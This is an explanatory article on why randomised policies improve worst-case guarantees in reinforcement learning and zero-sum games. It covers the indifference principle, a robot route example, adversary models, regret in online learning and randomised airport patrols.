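# Stochastic policies and the indifference principle in worst-case reinforcement learning

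## Policies, zero-sum games and worst-case objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, acting step by step in an environment, can collect as much reward as possible. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability and draws an action accordingly. Choosing at random never raises the expected reward in an environment that the agent fully knows, but it can raise it considerably when the environment or an opponent can respond to the policy. The best guarantee then often requires random choice, with probabilities that follow from the indifference principle of game theory.

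### Markov decision processes

The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a starting distribution. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position and speed. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. The dynamics, written P, give the probability P(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

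A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at each step. The return R(π, P) is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent follows policy π under dynamics P.

A policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a stationary deterministic policy is a list with one action per state, which is easy to store and justify. By contrast, Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a stochastic policy is hard to explain to practitioners because part of the decision is random.

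In one of his examples, which is small enough to solve by hand, the agent chooses between two actions in a starting state. Action a₁ leads to a good state G with probability p and otherwise to a bad state B. Action a₂ leads to G with probability 1 − p and otherwise to B. The reward is 1 in G and 0 in B, and both states lead straight back to the start. An agent that plays a₁ with probability x reaches G with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) after each visit to the starting state, and its expected return is that probability times γ/(1 − γ²).

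### Why a known environment needs no randomness

Suppose the agent knows that p = 0.8. The chance of reaching G is then 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x), which rises linearly from 0.2 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 1, so the agent should always play a₁. Mixing the two actions gives a weighted average of their chances of reaching G, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

The argument carries over to long tasks once the worth of an action includes its consequences. Let v(s) be the best expected return from state s onward. An action is worth its immediate reward plus γ times v at the next state, averaged over the possible next states, and v satisfies the Bellman equation:

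v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with the sum running over next states s′.

Grand-Clément proves that exactly one v solves the equation. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size, so repeated application makes all guesses converge to the same v. A deterministic policy that takes a maximising action in every state earns this v, and no other policy does better, however random it is or however long its memory. A policy that makes one choice and then collects v from the next state onward gets a weighted average of the actions' values, which is at most v(s). The same bound holds if it makes H choices before collecting v. Whatever it earns after H steps is weighted by γ^H, which goes to zero as H grows, so the bound also holds for a policy that makes all its own choices.

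A random policy can still tie with the best deterministic one. At p = 0.5, both actions are equally good, so every x gives the same return. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the state. For policies that react only to the current sensor reading, *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that acting deterministically at readings that identify the state doesn't reduce the best achievable return. Acting deterministically can reduce it where several states produce the same reading.

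### Zero-sum games

So far, P has been taken as given while the agent chooses. Game theory covers the case in which an opponent also chooses. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff matrix M describes the game. The first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the first player's payoff. Each row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's rows or columns, and its support is the set of options it gives positive probability. In a task with a single decision, a deterministic policy is a pure strategy and a stochastic policy is a mixed one.

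In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the first player must commit to a pure strategy before the second chooses, the second can always win, so the first can guarantee no more than −1. If the second player must commit first, the first player can get +1. A saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Rock-paper-scissors has none in pure strategies, because either player could gain by switching after a draw, and the loser could after any other result. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) apply this reasoning to reinforcement learning, where they also expect fixed choices to be easier to exploit than random ones.

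A player can remove this difficulty by choosing each of the three moves with probability 1/3. This mixed strategy is equally likely to win, lose or draw against any move, so its expected payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does. The opponent can use the same strategy to hold the first player to 0, so the two strategies form a saddle point. The probabilities follow from symmetry in this game and from the indifference principle in others.

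### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a saddle point of this kind. Write x and y for the two players' mixed strategies and xᵀMy for the expected payoff. Then

max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy.

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Both sides equal the value of the game. Strategies that achieve this value are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium, as *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) points out.

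The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) use the minimax theorem to answer whether it is better to move first or second in a zero-sum game. Moving first can't help, since the other player gets to reply, but under optimal play it doesn't hurt either. This assumes that the first mover reveals only the mixed strategy x, not the move drawn from it. An opponent who sees the drawn move is playing the pure version of rock-paper-scissors and can win every time. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* adds that the second mover does not need to mix. Once x is fixed, the second mover faces a known situation, and the averaging argument for known MDPs applies again. The guarantee covers only expected payoff, so a player who mixes perfectly can still lose a given round.

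The theorem assumes finitely many options. With infinitely many, the equality can fail, but it still holds if both sets of options are compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded), the payoff is continuous, and the players may mix. Suppose one player picks a number a between 0 and 1, the opponent picks b in the same range, and the player receives (a − b)² from the opponent. Without mixing, if the player moves first, the opponent copies a and the payoff is 0. If the opponent moves first, its best choice is b = 1/2, and the payoff is 1/4. If the player instead flips a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1, the expected payoff is at least 1/4 against every b, which closes the gap between the two values.

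Dropping either condition can leave a game without a value. If each player names a whole number and the larger one wins, the set of options is not compact. Whoever reveals a mixed strategy first will almost certainly lose, because the other player can name a number that the mixture rarely reaches. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and the payoff is discontinuous along certain lines. Even with mixed strategies, the first player can guarantee only 1/3, while the second cannot hold the first below 3/7.

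### The worst-case objective

An agent that does not know its environment can borrow this apparatus. The designer collects all the environments that seem plausible in an uncertainty set 𝒫, for example every P within the margin of error around transition probabilities that somebody estimated from data. The objective is then

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

An adversary picks the member of 𝒫 that is worst for the policy, and the maximin policy is the one whose worst case is highest. Grand-Clément treats this as a zero-sum game between the agent and "Nature". The rewards can be the uncertain part instead of the dynamics: Eysenbach and Levine pit a policy player against a reward player who selects from a set of reward functions. (Other worst-case objectives exist, notably regret, which compares the agent's reward with the best achievable in the environment that actually occurred.)

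In the two-action example, maximizing the minimum payoff over p makes a stochastic policy optimal. Suppose p is either 0 or 1. An agent that plays a₁ with probability x reaches G with probability x if p = 1 and 1 − x if p = 0, so its guarantee on each visit is the smaller of x and 1 − x. For each value of p, the payoff is linear in x and peaks at x = 0 or x = 1, where the policy is deterministic. The smaller of the two payoffs is 0 at both ends and peaks at 1/2 when x = 1/2.

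Randomising helps in this example because both actions depend on the same number p, so an adversary that makes a₁ worse must make a₂ better. If the adversary could choose separately for each action, it would make both worse, and randomising would not help. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) states the general result that randomising does not improve the worst case when the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair.

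Von Neumann's theorem also does not transfer automatically to tasks with many steps. The theorem relies on the return being linear, but in these tasks the return contains products of probabilities from successive decisions. Grand-Clément shows that the equality still holds when 𝒫 is compact and convex and the adversary can choose independently in each state.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" can mean that the agent knows the probabilities of the possible environments, that the environment is fixed but the agent has no probabilities for it, or that the environment responds to the policy. Only the last is adaptive uncertainty. The agent's return depends on which kind it faces. By Grand-Clément's formulas with γ = 0.9, an agent that knew that p was 0, or that it was 1, would earn 4.74.

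| Policy | A fair coin sets p once (average) | p is fixed but unknown (worst case) | An adversary resets p at every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 2.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| a₁ first, then always the action that the first result favours | 4.29 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Fair coin first, then always the action that the first result favours | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0.45 |

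When the probabilities are known, randomizing does not help the agent. The first two policies tie, and so do the last two. If p is redrawn at random at every visit, the agent can treat the draw as part of the dynamics and has an ordinary MDP. If p is drawn at random once, what the agent has learned so far becomes part of the state, and the averaging argument applies to the enlarged problem. Eysenbach and Levine count it as a strength of stochastic policies that they eventually try everything. In their example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and an agent may search the wrong jar forever. But their agent does not remember earlier attempts. Flipping a coin before each look takes two looks on average. An agent with memory can use a deterministic policy, looking left and then right, which takes one and a half looks on average if both jars are equally likely.

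When p is fixed but unknown, most of the gain comes from learning. A deterministic agent that tries a₁ and corrects itself guarantees 3.84, and flipping a coin on the first visit adds 0.45. No policy can guarantee more than the resulting 4.29, because its worst case cannot exceed its average in the first column, where no policy can do better than even odds on the first visit. The adversary in this column is used to measure the guarantee. The real environment is not chosen to oppose the policy, so an agent that always plays a₁ may do well by luck.

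Under adaptive uncertainty, p depends on what the agent is going to do, so the agent can't count on a favourable p. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages to get past a filter. If the adversary reads the policy but must pick p once and keep it, the middle column still applies, because its minimum already assumes the least favourable p for each policy. If the adversary can choose p again at every visit, what the agent learned on the first visit is no longer useful. The learning policies become predictable once they settle on an action, and their returns fall to 0 and 0.45, while the agent that keeps flipping its coin still earns 2.37.

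## The indifference principle

Equal probabilities gave the best guarantee in the two-action example and in rock-paper-scissors because the options in those games are symmetric. When the options differ, the best probabilities are usually unequal and can be calculated using the indifference principle. According to this principle, every option that a player uses with positive probability at an equilibrium gives that player the same expected payoff.

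To prove the principle, suppose a player divides its choices between two options, worth 5 and 4 against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Moving a tenth of the probability from the second to the first would raise the player's expected payoff by 0.1. At an equilibrium no player can gain by switching alone, so any two options the player uses must be worth the same. Karlin and Peres (2015) give this argument in their textbook *Game Theory, Alive*, and it works for any payoffs and any number of options. An option the player never uses can be worth less than the others but not more, since otherwise the player would gain by using it.

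For a payoff matrix M with value V, and strategies x for the agent and y for the adversary, the conditions are:

- for every row i, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼyⱼ = V if xᵢ > 0, and Σⱼ Mᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ V if xᵢ = 0;
- for every column j, Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ = V if yⱼ > 0, and Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ V if yⱼ = 0.

Karlin and Peres also prove that, conversely, any pair of strategies that meets all of these conditions is an equilibrium and both strategies are optimal. The column conditions ensure that the agent gets at least V whatever the adversary does, and the row conditions ensure that the adversary can keep the agent from getting more than V. The equalities alone are not enough to prove this.

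### A robot with two routes

A robot must deliver a package by route A or route B, and an adversary can disturb one of the two. Route A is faster but suffers more from a disturbance.

| | Adversary disturbs A | Adversary disturbs B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes A | 0 | 10 |
| Robot takes B | 6 | 2 |

A robot that always takes A guarantees 0, and one that always takes B guarantees 2, so 2 is the best deterministic guarantee. Now let the robot take A with probability x. Its expected reward is 6(1 − x) if the adversary disturbs A, and 10x + 2(1 − x) if the adversary disturbs B. Setting the two equal gives

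6 − 6x = 2 + 8x, so x = 4/14 = 2/7.

At x = 2/7, both sides equal 30/7, or about 4.29, which is more than twice the deterministic guarantee. The robot earns this on average whichever route the adversary disturbs.

The solution can be plotted as two straight lines, with x on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical. As x goes from 0 to 1, the line for a disturbance on A falls from 6 to 0, and the line for a disturbance on B rises from 2 to 10. A policy-aware adversary, which knows x but not the route the robot will sample, picks the disturbance whose line is lower at that x, so the robot's guaranteed expected reward is the lower of the two values. This guarantee rises until the lines cross and then falls, so it is highest at the crossing.

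| Probability of taking A | Reward if A is disturbed | Reward if B is disturbed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/7 | 5.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 2/7 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The same shape appears in a worked example in the teaching notes *Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games and Mixed Strategies*. The row player's first option gives a payoff of 3 or 2, and the second gives 1 or 4, depending on the column. The row player's worst-case expected payoff rises from 1.00 when it never uses the first option to 2.50 when it uses that option three times in four, then falls to 2.00 when it always uses it.

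### The link to linear programming

Each player's problem is a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The agent looks for probabilities x and the largest number v such that Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j. The adversary looks for probabilities y and the smallest number w such that Σⱼ Mᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ w for every row i. By the minimax theorem, the optimal v and w both equal V.

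The amount by which an inequality has room to spare is its slack. For the agent, the slack in column j is what it earns there above V. Averaging these slacks with the adversary's optimal probabilities gives

Σⱼ yⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ − V) = xᵀMy − V = 0.

No term in the sum can be negative, so every term must be zero. If the adversary uses column j (yⱼ > 0), the slack in that column is therefore zero, and the agent earns exactly V against it. The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows that each option the agent uses also earns exactly V. This proves the indifference principle again, this time without shifting probability between options.

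In linear programming, this result is called complementary slackness. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) states it for linear programs in general, where two lists of non-negative numbers pair up so that at least one number in each pair is zero. Here, each pair consists of an option's probability and its slack. Both can be zero, in which case a player leaves out an option that would have done just as well. The paper also gives a stronger result, strict complementarity, which says that there is always a pair of solutions with exactly one zero in each pair of numbers.

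A game from Karlin and Peres illustrates this distinction. A submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber drops one bomb without seeing it. The bomber does best by choosing one of the four mid-side squares at random, which hits with probability 1/4. One optimal strategy for the submarine is to choose evenly among the eight positions that avoid the centre. Against this, a bomb on a corner also hits with probability 1/4, although the bomber never targets corners. Suppose the submarine instead chooses evenly among the four positions that include the centre with probability 1/8, and evenly among the other eight with probability 7/8. A bomb on a mid-side square still hits with probability 1/4, but a bomb on a corner hits with probability only 7/32. This strategy is also optimal, and against it the corners are strictly worse for the bomber than the mid-sides.

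### Whose probabilities make whom indifferent

In the route game, the robot's probability of 2/7 was chosen to make the adversary's two options equally good for the adversary. The robot is indifferent between its own routes only if the adversary chooses the right probability y of disturbing A. Route A is worth 10(1 − y) to the robot and route B is worth 6y + 2(1 − y). These are equal when y = 4/7, and both are then worth 30/7. According to an open textbook from Runestone Academy, the adversary has to make them equal because the robot would otherwise take the route worth more, at the adversary's expense.

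It is easy to attach the probabilities to the wrong player, because one might expect the robot to favour the route that pays it more. But its probabilities depend on how much damage each disturbance would do. A disturbance on A costs the robot 10 if the robot is there, and a disturbance on B costs it 4. The adversary is indifferent when the expected damage is the same:

10x = 4(1 − x).

This again gives x = 2/7. The robot spends less time on A because it has more to lose there.

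Surprisingly, raising the reward on an undisturbed A from 10 to 20 makes the robot take A less often. The equation becomes 20x = 4(1 − x), so the robot takes A only one time in six. The adversary now disturbs A three times in four instead of four in seven. The robot's guarantee still increases from 30/7 to 5, but most of the gain comes on route B, which the adversary now disturbs less often.

Karlin and Peres's opening example, Pick a Hand, works in the same way. One player hides either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and the other picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The chooser's best strategy is to pick the left hand with probability 2/3, even though the right hand may hold two coins. If she always picked the same hand, the hider could use the other and she would get nothing. Mixing guarantees her an average of 2/3 of a coin.

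### Equalising is not enough

An equalising policy earns the same expected reward whichever option the adversary plays. Looking for such a policy works for the robot, whose 2/7 policy is equalising, but it may not solve every worst-case problem.

Suppose the robot may also stay at home for a sure reward of 1. Always staying home equalises, because it earns 1 whether the adversary disturbs A or B, but it guarantees less than a quarter of what the robot can get by mixing the two routes. Staying home half the time and otherwise mixing the routes in the usual proportions also equalises, and it guarantees about 2.64. Both policies fail the column conditions, which require at least V = 30/7 in every column. They also fail the row conditions, because at least one of the routes is worth 30/7 or more whatever the adversary does, so a policy that ever stays home isn't a best response.

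An optimal policy need not give the same reward against every option the adversary has. Suppose the adversary can also disturb nothing, in which case route A gives a reward of 10 and route B gives 6. Under the 2/7 policy the robot would then get 50/7, or about 7.14, compared with 30/7 under either disturbance, so the adversary won't choose this option. The column conditions allow this difference, and the policy is still optimal. If the designer insisted on the same reward in all three cases, the robot could only stay at home, because using either route at all makes its reward higher when nothing is disturbed than when the adversary disturbs that route.

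This enlarged game also answers half of an exercise from Karlin and Peres. In any game with two options for each player, some pair of optimal strategies is either both pure or both fully mixed, meaning that each strategy uses every option. With three options each, this can fail. It fails here because the robot never stays home and the adversary never holds back, so each uses exactly two of the three options.

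Some games don't require mixing. In an example from the same book, the agent's first option pays 2 or 3, depending on the adversary's choice, and its second pays 1 or 0. The agent can guarantee 2 with its first option, and the adversary can hold it to 2 by making the choice that pays 2 against that option. This is a saddle point in pure strategies, so a deterministic policy is optimal. If x is the probability of the first option, equalising the payoffs means solving 2x + (1 − x) = 3x, which gives x = 1/2 and a payoff of 1.5 whatever the adversary chooses. Both payoffs increase with x, so their minimum does too, and it is largest at x = 1. It is therefore worth looking for a pure saddle point before solving any equations.

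In larger games one must also find which options belong to the support. Karlin and Peres illustrate this with a game called Plus One, in which both players write down a whole number from 1 to n. A player whose number is higher by exactly one wins 1 from the other, but a player whose number is higher by two or more pays the other 2. Both players can ignore the numbers from 4 upwards, because writing one of them never earns more than writing 1, whatever the opponent writes. Equalising the average payoffs of the remaining options gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, each of which earns 0 on average against this strategy. Writing 4 loses 1.25 on average and writing a higher number loses 2, so the inequalities hold and the solution is complete.

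### Why an indifferent player should mix

At the equilibrium of the route game, the adversary disturbs A with probability 4/7, so the robot earns 30/7 on route A, on route B or with any mixture of the two. One objection to the principle is that the robot then seems to have no reason to choose 2/7 over 1/2, or to randomise at all. An indifferent player seems to mix in the right proportions only to satisfy the opponent's indifference equation.

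The objection holds only if the adversary's probability of 4/7 is fixed. In a worst-case problem, the robot commits to a policy first and a policy-aware adversary responds to it. If the robot moves to x = 1/2, the adversary disturbs A every time and the robot earns 3. If the robot always takes A, it earns 0. The robot is indifferent between the two routes when the adversary's probabilities stay the same, but it is not indifferent between policies, because the adversary's response changes with the policy. The robot therefore has a reason to choose x = 2/7 for its own benefit, since no other policy guarantees as much.

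For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't require the adversary to play its own part of the equilibrium. At x = 2/7 the adversary is indifferent too, and it may disturb A every time, B every time or switch between them according to some private whim. The robot gets 30/7 on average in each case. *Game Theory, Alive* describes the value of a game accordingly, as an amount that a player can guarantee even if the opponent knows the player's strategy. (As before, the strategy means the probabilities, not the draw.)

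This protection lowers the robot's expected return when the adversary is weaker than the robot assumed. If the adversary disturbs each route half the time, route A is worth 5 and route B is worth 4. A robot that knew this would always take A, whereas the 2/7 policy earns 30/7, which is 5/7 less. The reply from commitment therefore justifies mixing for an agent that wants the best guarantee. An agent with good reason to believe the adversary will not respond should choose the better route.

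The reply also requires the robot to be committed to following its draw. Once the robot has drawn route B and the adversary has chosen without seeing the draw, the robot does equally well in expectation whether it follows the draw or ignores it. This is harmless if the designer has written the probabilities into the robot's program, since the program carries out the draw and the adversary responds to the program. It is more of a problem for two people who choose at the same moment and have no program to read.

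In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proved the purification theorem, which shows how a mixed equilibrium can arise among players who never randomise. Each player's payoffs depend slightly on a factor that the opponent can't observe, and the player responds to that factor by a deterministic rule. In almost all finite games, as the effect of these factors shrinks to zero, the frequencies with which the players choose their options approach the probabilities of the mixed equilibrium.

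In the route game, suppose the state of the robot's battery adds a bonus u to the reward on route A, where u is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1. The adversary gets a bonus w for disturbing A, drawn independently from the same range. Each player knows only its own bonus. In equilibrium, the robot takes A when u is above 0.4, which happens 30% of the time, and the adversary disturbs A when w is above −0.2, which happens 60% of the time.

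These rules are best responses to each other. If the adversary disturbs A 60% of the time, route A is worth 4 + u to the robot and route B is worth 4.4, so the robot should take A exactly when u exceeds 0.4. If the robot takes A 30% of the time, it earns 4.2 from the routes when the adversary disturbs A and 4.4 when the adversary disturbs B. (Both figures leave out the battery bonus, which the adversary can't affect.) Before w is counted, disturbing A is therefore better for the adversary by 0.2, so it should disturb A unless w falls below −0.2. Neither player is indifferent except at the exact thresholds. When the bonuses range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the robot takes A about 28.7% of the time and the adversary disturbs A about 57.4% of the time, close to 2/7 and 4/7.

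On this account, a mixed strategy may describe what others can predict about a player rather than how the player decides. The game theorist Milchtaich similarly interprets a mixed strategy as a possibly incomplete probabilistic description of a choice, not a procedure for choosing at random. This makes the equilibrium more believable as an account of how people behave, since few people deliberately randomize their decisions.

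Purification changes less for a robot's designer than it seems to. The battery's charge can replace the die only while the adversary can't measure it. An adversary that could measure the charge would know the route in advance and could disturb that route, limiting the robot to 2 on B and to its bonus alone on A. A robot without private information that varies in the right proportions still needs a random number generator. Commitment is therefore the stronger reason to randomise deliberately when the aim is a worst-case guarantee.

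### Laplace's principle of the same name

Probability theory has a different principle of indifference, also known as the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. It recommends treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. In game theory, indifference means that expected payoffs are equal. The probabilities that produce this equality depend on the payoffs, and are themselves equal only in special cases such as rock-paper-scissors.

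The two principles lead to different choices in the route game. If the robot doesn't know which route the adversary will disturb, Laplace's rule assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. Route A is then worth 5 and route B is worth 4, so the robot always takes A, and its guarantee is 0. One could misapply the rule to the robot's own choice and have it flip a fair coin between the routes. That guarantees 3, which is better than either route alone but well short of 30/7.

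Laplace's rule is also sensitive to how one lists the possibilities. Suppose the adversary can disturb A with either a roadblock or a false traffic report, and both have the same effect on the robot. The rule now gives each of the three possibilities probability 1/3, so A is disturbed with probability 2/3. Route A is worth 10/3 and route B is worth 14/3, so the robot should switch to B, although nothing about the routes has changed. The game-theoretic solution doesn't change, because the two disturbances give identical columns in the payoff matrix and leave the robot's equation the same. The robot still takes A with probability 2/7, and the adversary can divide its 4/7 between the roadblock and the false report in any proportion.

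## What the adversary can observe

The guarantee of 30/7 holds against a policy-aware adversary, which knows the robot's probabilities but not the route it will draw. If the adversary knows less or more than this, the best policy changes even though the payoffs stay the same.

### Three adversaries for the same robot

As before, the robot should always take A if the disturbance hits each route half the time whatever the robot does, and should take A with probability 2/7 against a policy-aware adversary. An action-aware adversary sees which route the robot has drawn and disturbs it. The robot then gets 0 on A and 2 on B, so taking A with probability x gives an expected reward of 2(1 − x), which is highest when the robot never takes A.

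| Policy | Fixed 50/50 disturbance | Policy-aware adversary | Action-aware adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A with probability 2/7 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 1.43 |

In terms of the payoff matrix M, a policy x earns

- Σᵢ xᵢ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼyⱼ) against a fixed disturbance y;
- minⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ) against a policy-aware adversary;
- Σᵢ xᵢ (minⱼ Mᵢⱼ) against an action-aware adversary.

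Against a fixed disturbance or an action-aware adversary, each action has a value that does not depend on x, so some deterministic policy is optimal by the averaging argument for known environments. A policy-aware adversary has to choose one column for all the actions the agent might draw, and a column that is bad for one action may not be bad for another. Randomising can therefore raise the guarantee only if the adversary responds to the probabilities and has to choose before it learns the draw.

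The adversary a designer should assume depends on the source of the uncertainty. In *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) suggest an action-aware adversary for managing a portfolio. For a make-to-order factory, they consider it too pessimistic to assume that the time between orders depends on how fast the factory is working.

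### Learning over many rounds

Online learning extends the problem to a player that has to learn while it plays. On each of T rounds, the player picks one of k actions, the adversary gives every action a loss between 0 and 1, and the player incurs the loss of its chosen action. The player's standard regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action on the same rounds. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the player's average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed action, or below it.

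*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all the losses in advance, from an adaptive one, whose losses can depend on the player's earlier actions. Either may know the player's algorithm, but neither sees the action the player draws in the current round before setting that round's losses.

With only two actions, an adversary can make any deterministic player's regret grow linearly. The adversary gives loss 1 to the action the player is about to take and loss 0 to the other, so the player loses T over T rounds. The two actions' total losses add up to T, so at least one action has a total of at most T/2, and the player's regret is at least T/2. For example, suppose a player always picks the action with the smaller total loss so far and breaks ties in favour of the first. If the loss alternates between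 the two actions, starting with the first, this player incurs a loss every round, while always playing either action would incur a loss in only half the rounds.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) point out in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* that an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can foresee its moves without watching the game, so an adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one.

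An adversary facing a randomised player knows at most how likely each action is. A player that flips a fair coin loses 1/2 per round on average to the alternating losses, so it has no regret. But if the first action always has loss 0 and the second always has loss 1, the same player's regret is T/2, so a player must also shift its probabilities towards actions that have had low losses. Multiplicative weights does this by keeping a weight for each action, shrinking it exponentially with the action's loss, and drawing actions in proportion to their weights. With a suitable step size, its regret is at most √(T ln k / 2), or about 59 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. The deterministic player's regret can reach 5,000 or more over the same number of rounds.

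Exp3 is a related algorithm for players that observe only the loss of the action they took. It divides that loss by the probability of taking the action, which makes its loss estimates correct on average even for actions it rarely tries. Arora and colleagues cite a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k), which is about 312 in the same example. This bound also holds against adaptive adversaries.

Earlier draws can still help an adversary if they have lasting effects. Ben-David and colleagues discuss paging, in which a computer has a fast memory with room for K pages. When a program requests a page outside this memory, the algorithm must fetch it and choose another to remove. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than K times as many fetches as an optimal plan that knows every request in advance. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised algorithm can reduce this factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K,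 which for 100 pages is about 5.2 instead of 100. But an adaptive adversary can see which pages the algorithm has removed and request one of them.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that when the adversary can see the algorithm's earlier moves, randomising gives no better guarantee than a deterministic algorithm, provided both are compared with the best plan in hindsight. Their proof covers any game in which an algorithm answers a series of requests and has finitely many possible answers. Because both sides can see all earlier moves, either the adversary has a strategy that defeats every deterministic algorithm, or some deterministic algorithm withstands every adversary. In the first case, the adversary's strategy also defeats every randomised algorithm, since a randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones.

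### Policy regret

Standard regret is hard to interpret when the adversary adapts. It compares the player's loss with what another action would have lost on the same rounds, although the adversary might have set different losses if the player had acted differently. An algorithm could achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into giving every action loss 1, because all the alternatives would then look equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) makes the same objection to standard regret.

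Arora and colleagues instead compare the player with one that had played differently from the beginning. Let fₜ give the loss on round t as a function of all the actions up to then, and let X₁, …, Xₜ be the player's actual actions. Policy regret is

E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over actions y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

Policy regret equals standard regret against an oblivious adversary, but otherwise the two can differ widely. For example, suppose an adversary assigns a loss of 1 whenever the player repeats its previous action and 0 when it switches. Over T rounds, a player that always picks the first action incurs a loss of 1 on every round after the first. Its standard regret is T − 1, because the second action would have had a loss of 0 on each of those rounds. However, its policy regret is 0, because a player that always picked the second action would have had the same total loss.

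Zero policy regret means only that no constant action would have done better. The player could still have done better by alternating between actions, which would have incurred no loss. Arora and colleagues also prove bounds for comparisons with action sequences that switch a limited number of times.

No algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the player's first move. Let y be an action that the player picks on the first round with probability p > 0. From the second round on, every action has loss 1 if the player began with y and loss 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas playing any other action throughout would have given a loss of 0. With two actions, the adversary can choose y so that p is at least 1/2. Standard regret is 0 because all actions have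 the same loss on each round.

If the adversary's losses depend only on the current action and the m before it, the player can recover from mistakes. Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a block can depend on earlier blocks, so in a long block the average mostly reflects how the adversary responds to steady use of one action. But longer blocks give the player fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, the best block length gives a policy regret bound that grows as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for standard regret. They left open whether the blocks are necessary.

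### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Airport police can hardly hide their habits from someone who watches for weeks, so they are in effect committed to a policy. Before 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day and chose its location from a fixed, repeating sequence. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues note in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010) that an attacker could have used the sequence to predict the location on any given date. In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR to draw checkpoint schedules at random, and in November they extended it to dog patrols in the airport's eight terminals.

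*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain et al., 2009) explains how ARMOR chooses the probabilities. For each type of attacker, such as a smuggler or a terrorist, ARMOR has a table of payoffs to both sides for every combination of patrol and target. It looks for the probabilities that maximize the police's expected payoff when each type of attacker observes those probabilities and picks its best target. It then uses them to draw a schedule, which officers can override. Frequent overrides would alter the probabilities, so the program displays a warning when an officer forbids a likely combination of checkpoints or forces an unlikely one.

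In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy before the other responds. The game between the police and an attacker is not zero-sum, because the attacker may gain publicity even if caught. Committing first can be an advantage in such a game. In an example from Pita and colleagues, the first player gets 2 at the only pure equilibrium if both players move at once. If the first player instead commits to an even mixture of its two options, the other player's best response changes and the first player gets 3.5.

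The police may not know whether an attacker has watched them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that the best strategy for the police to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once, provided that the attacker can strike only one target and a patrol may skip any of the targets on its schedule. The police can therefore use the same probabilities whether or not the attacker has watched them. If the attacker can strike several targets, the two strategies may differ.

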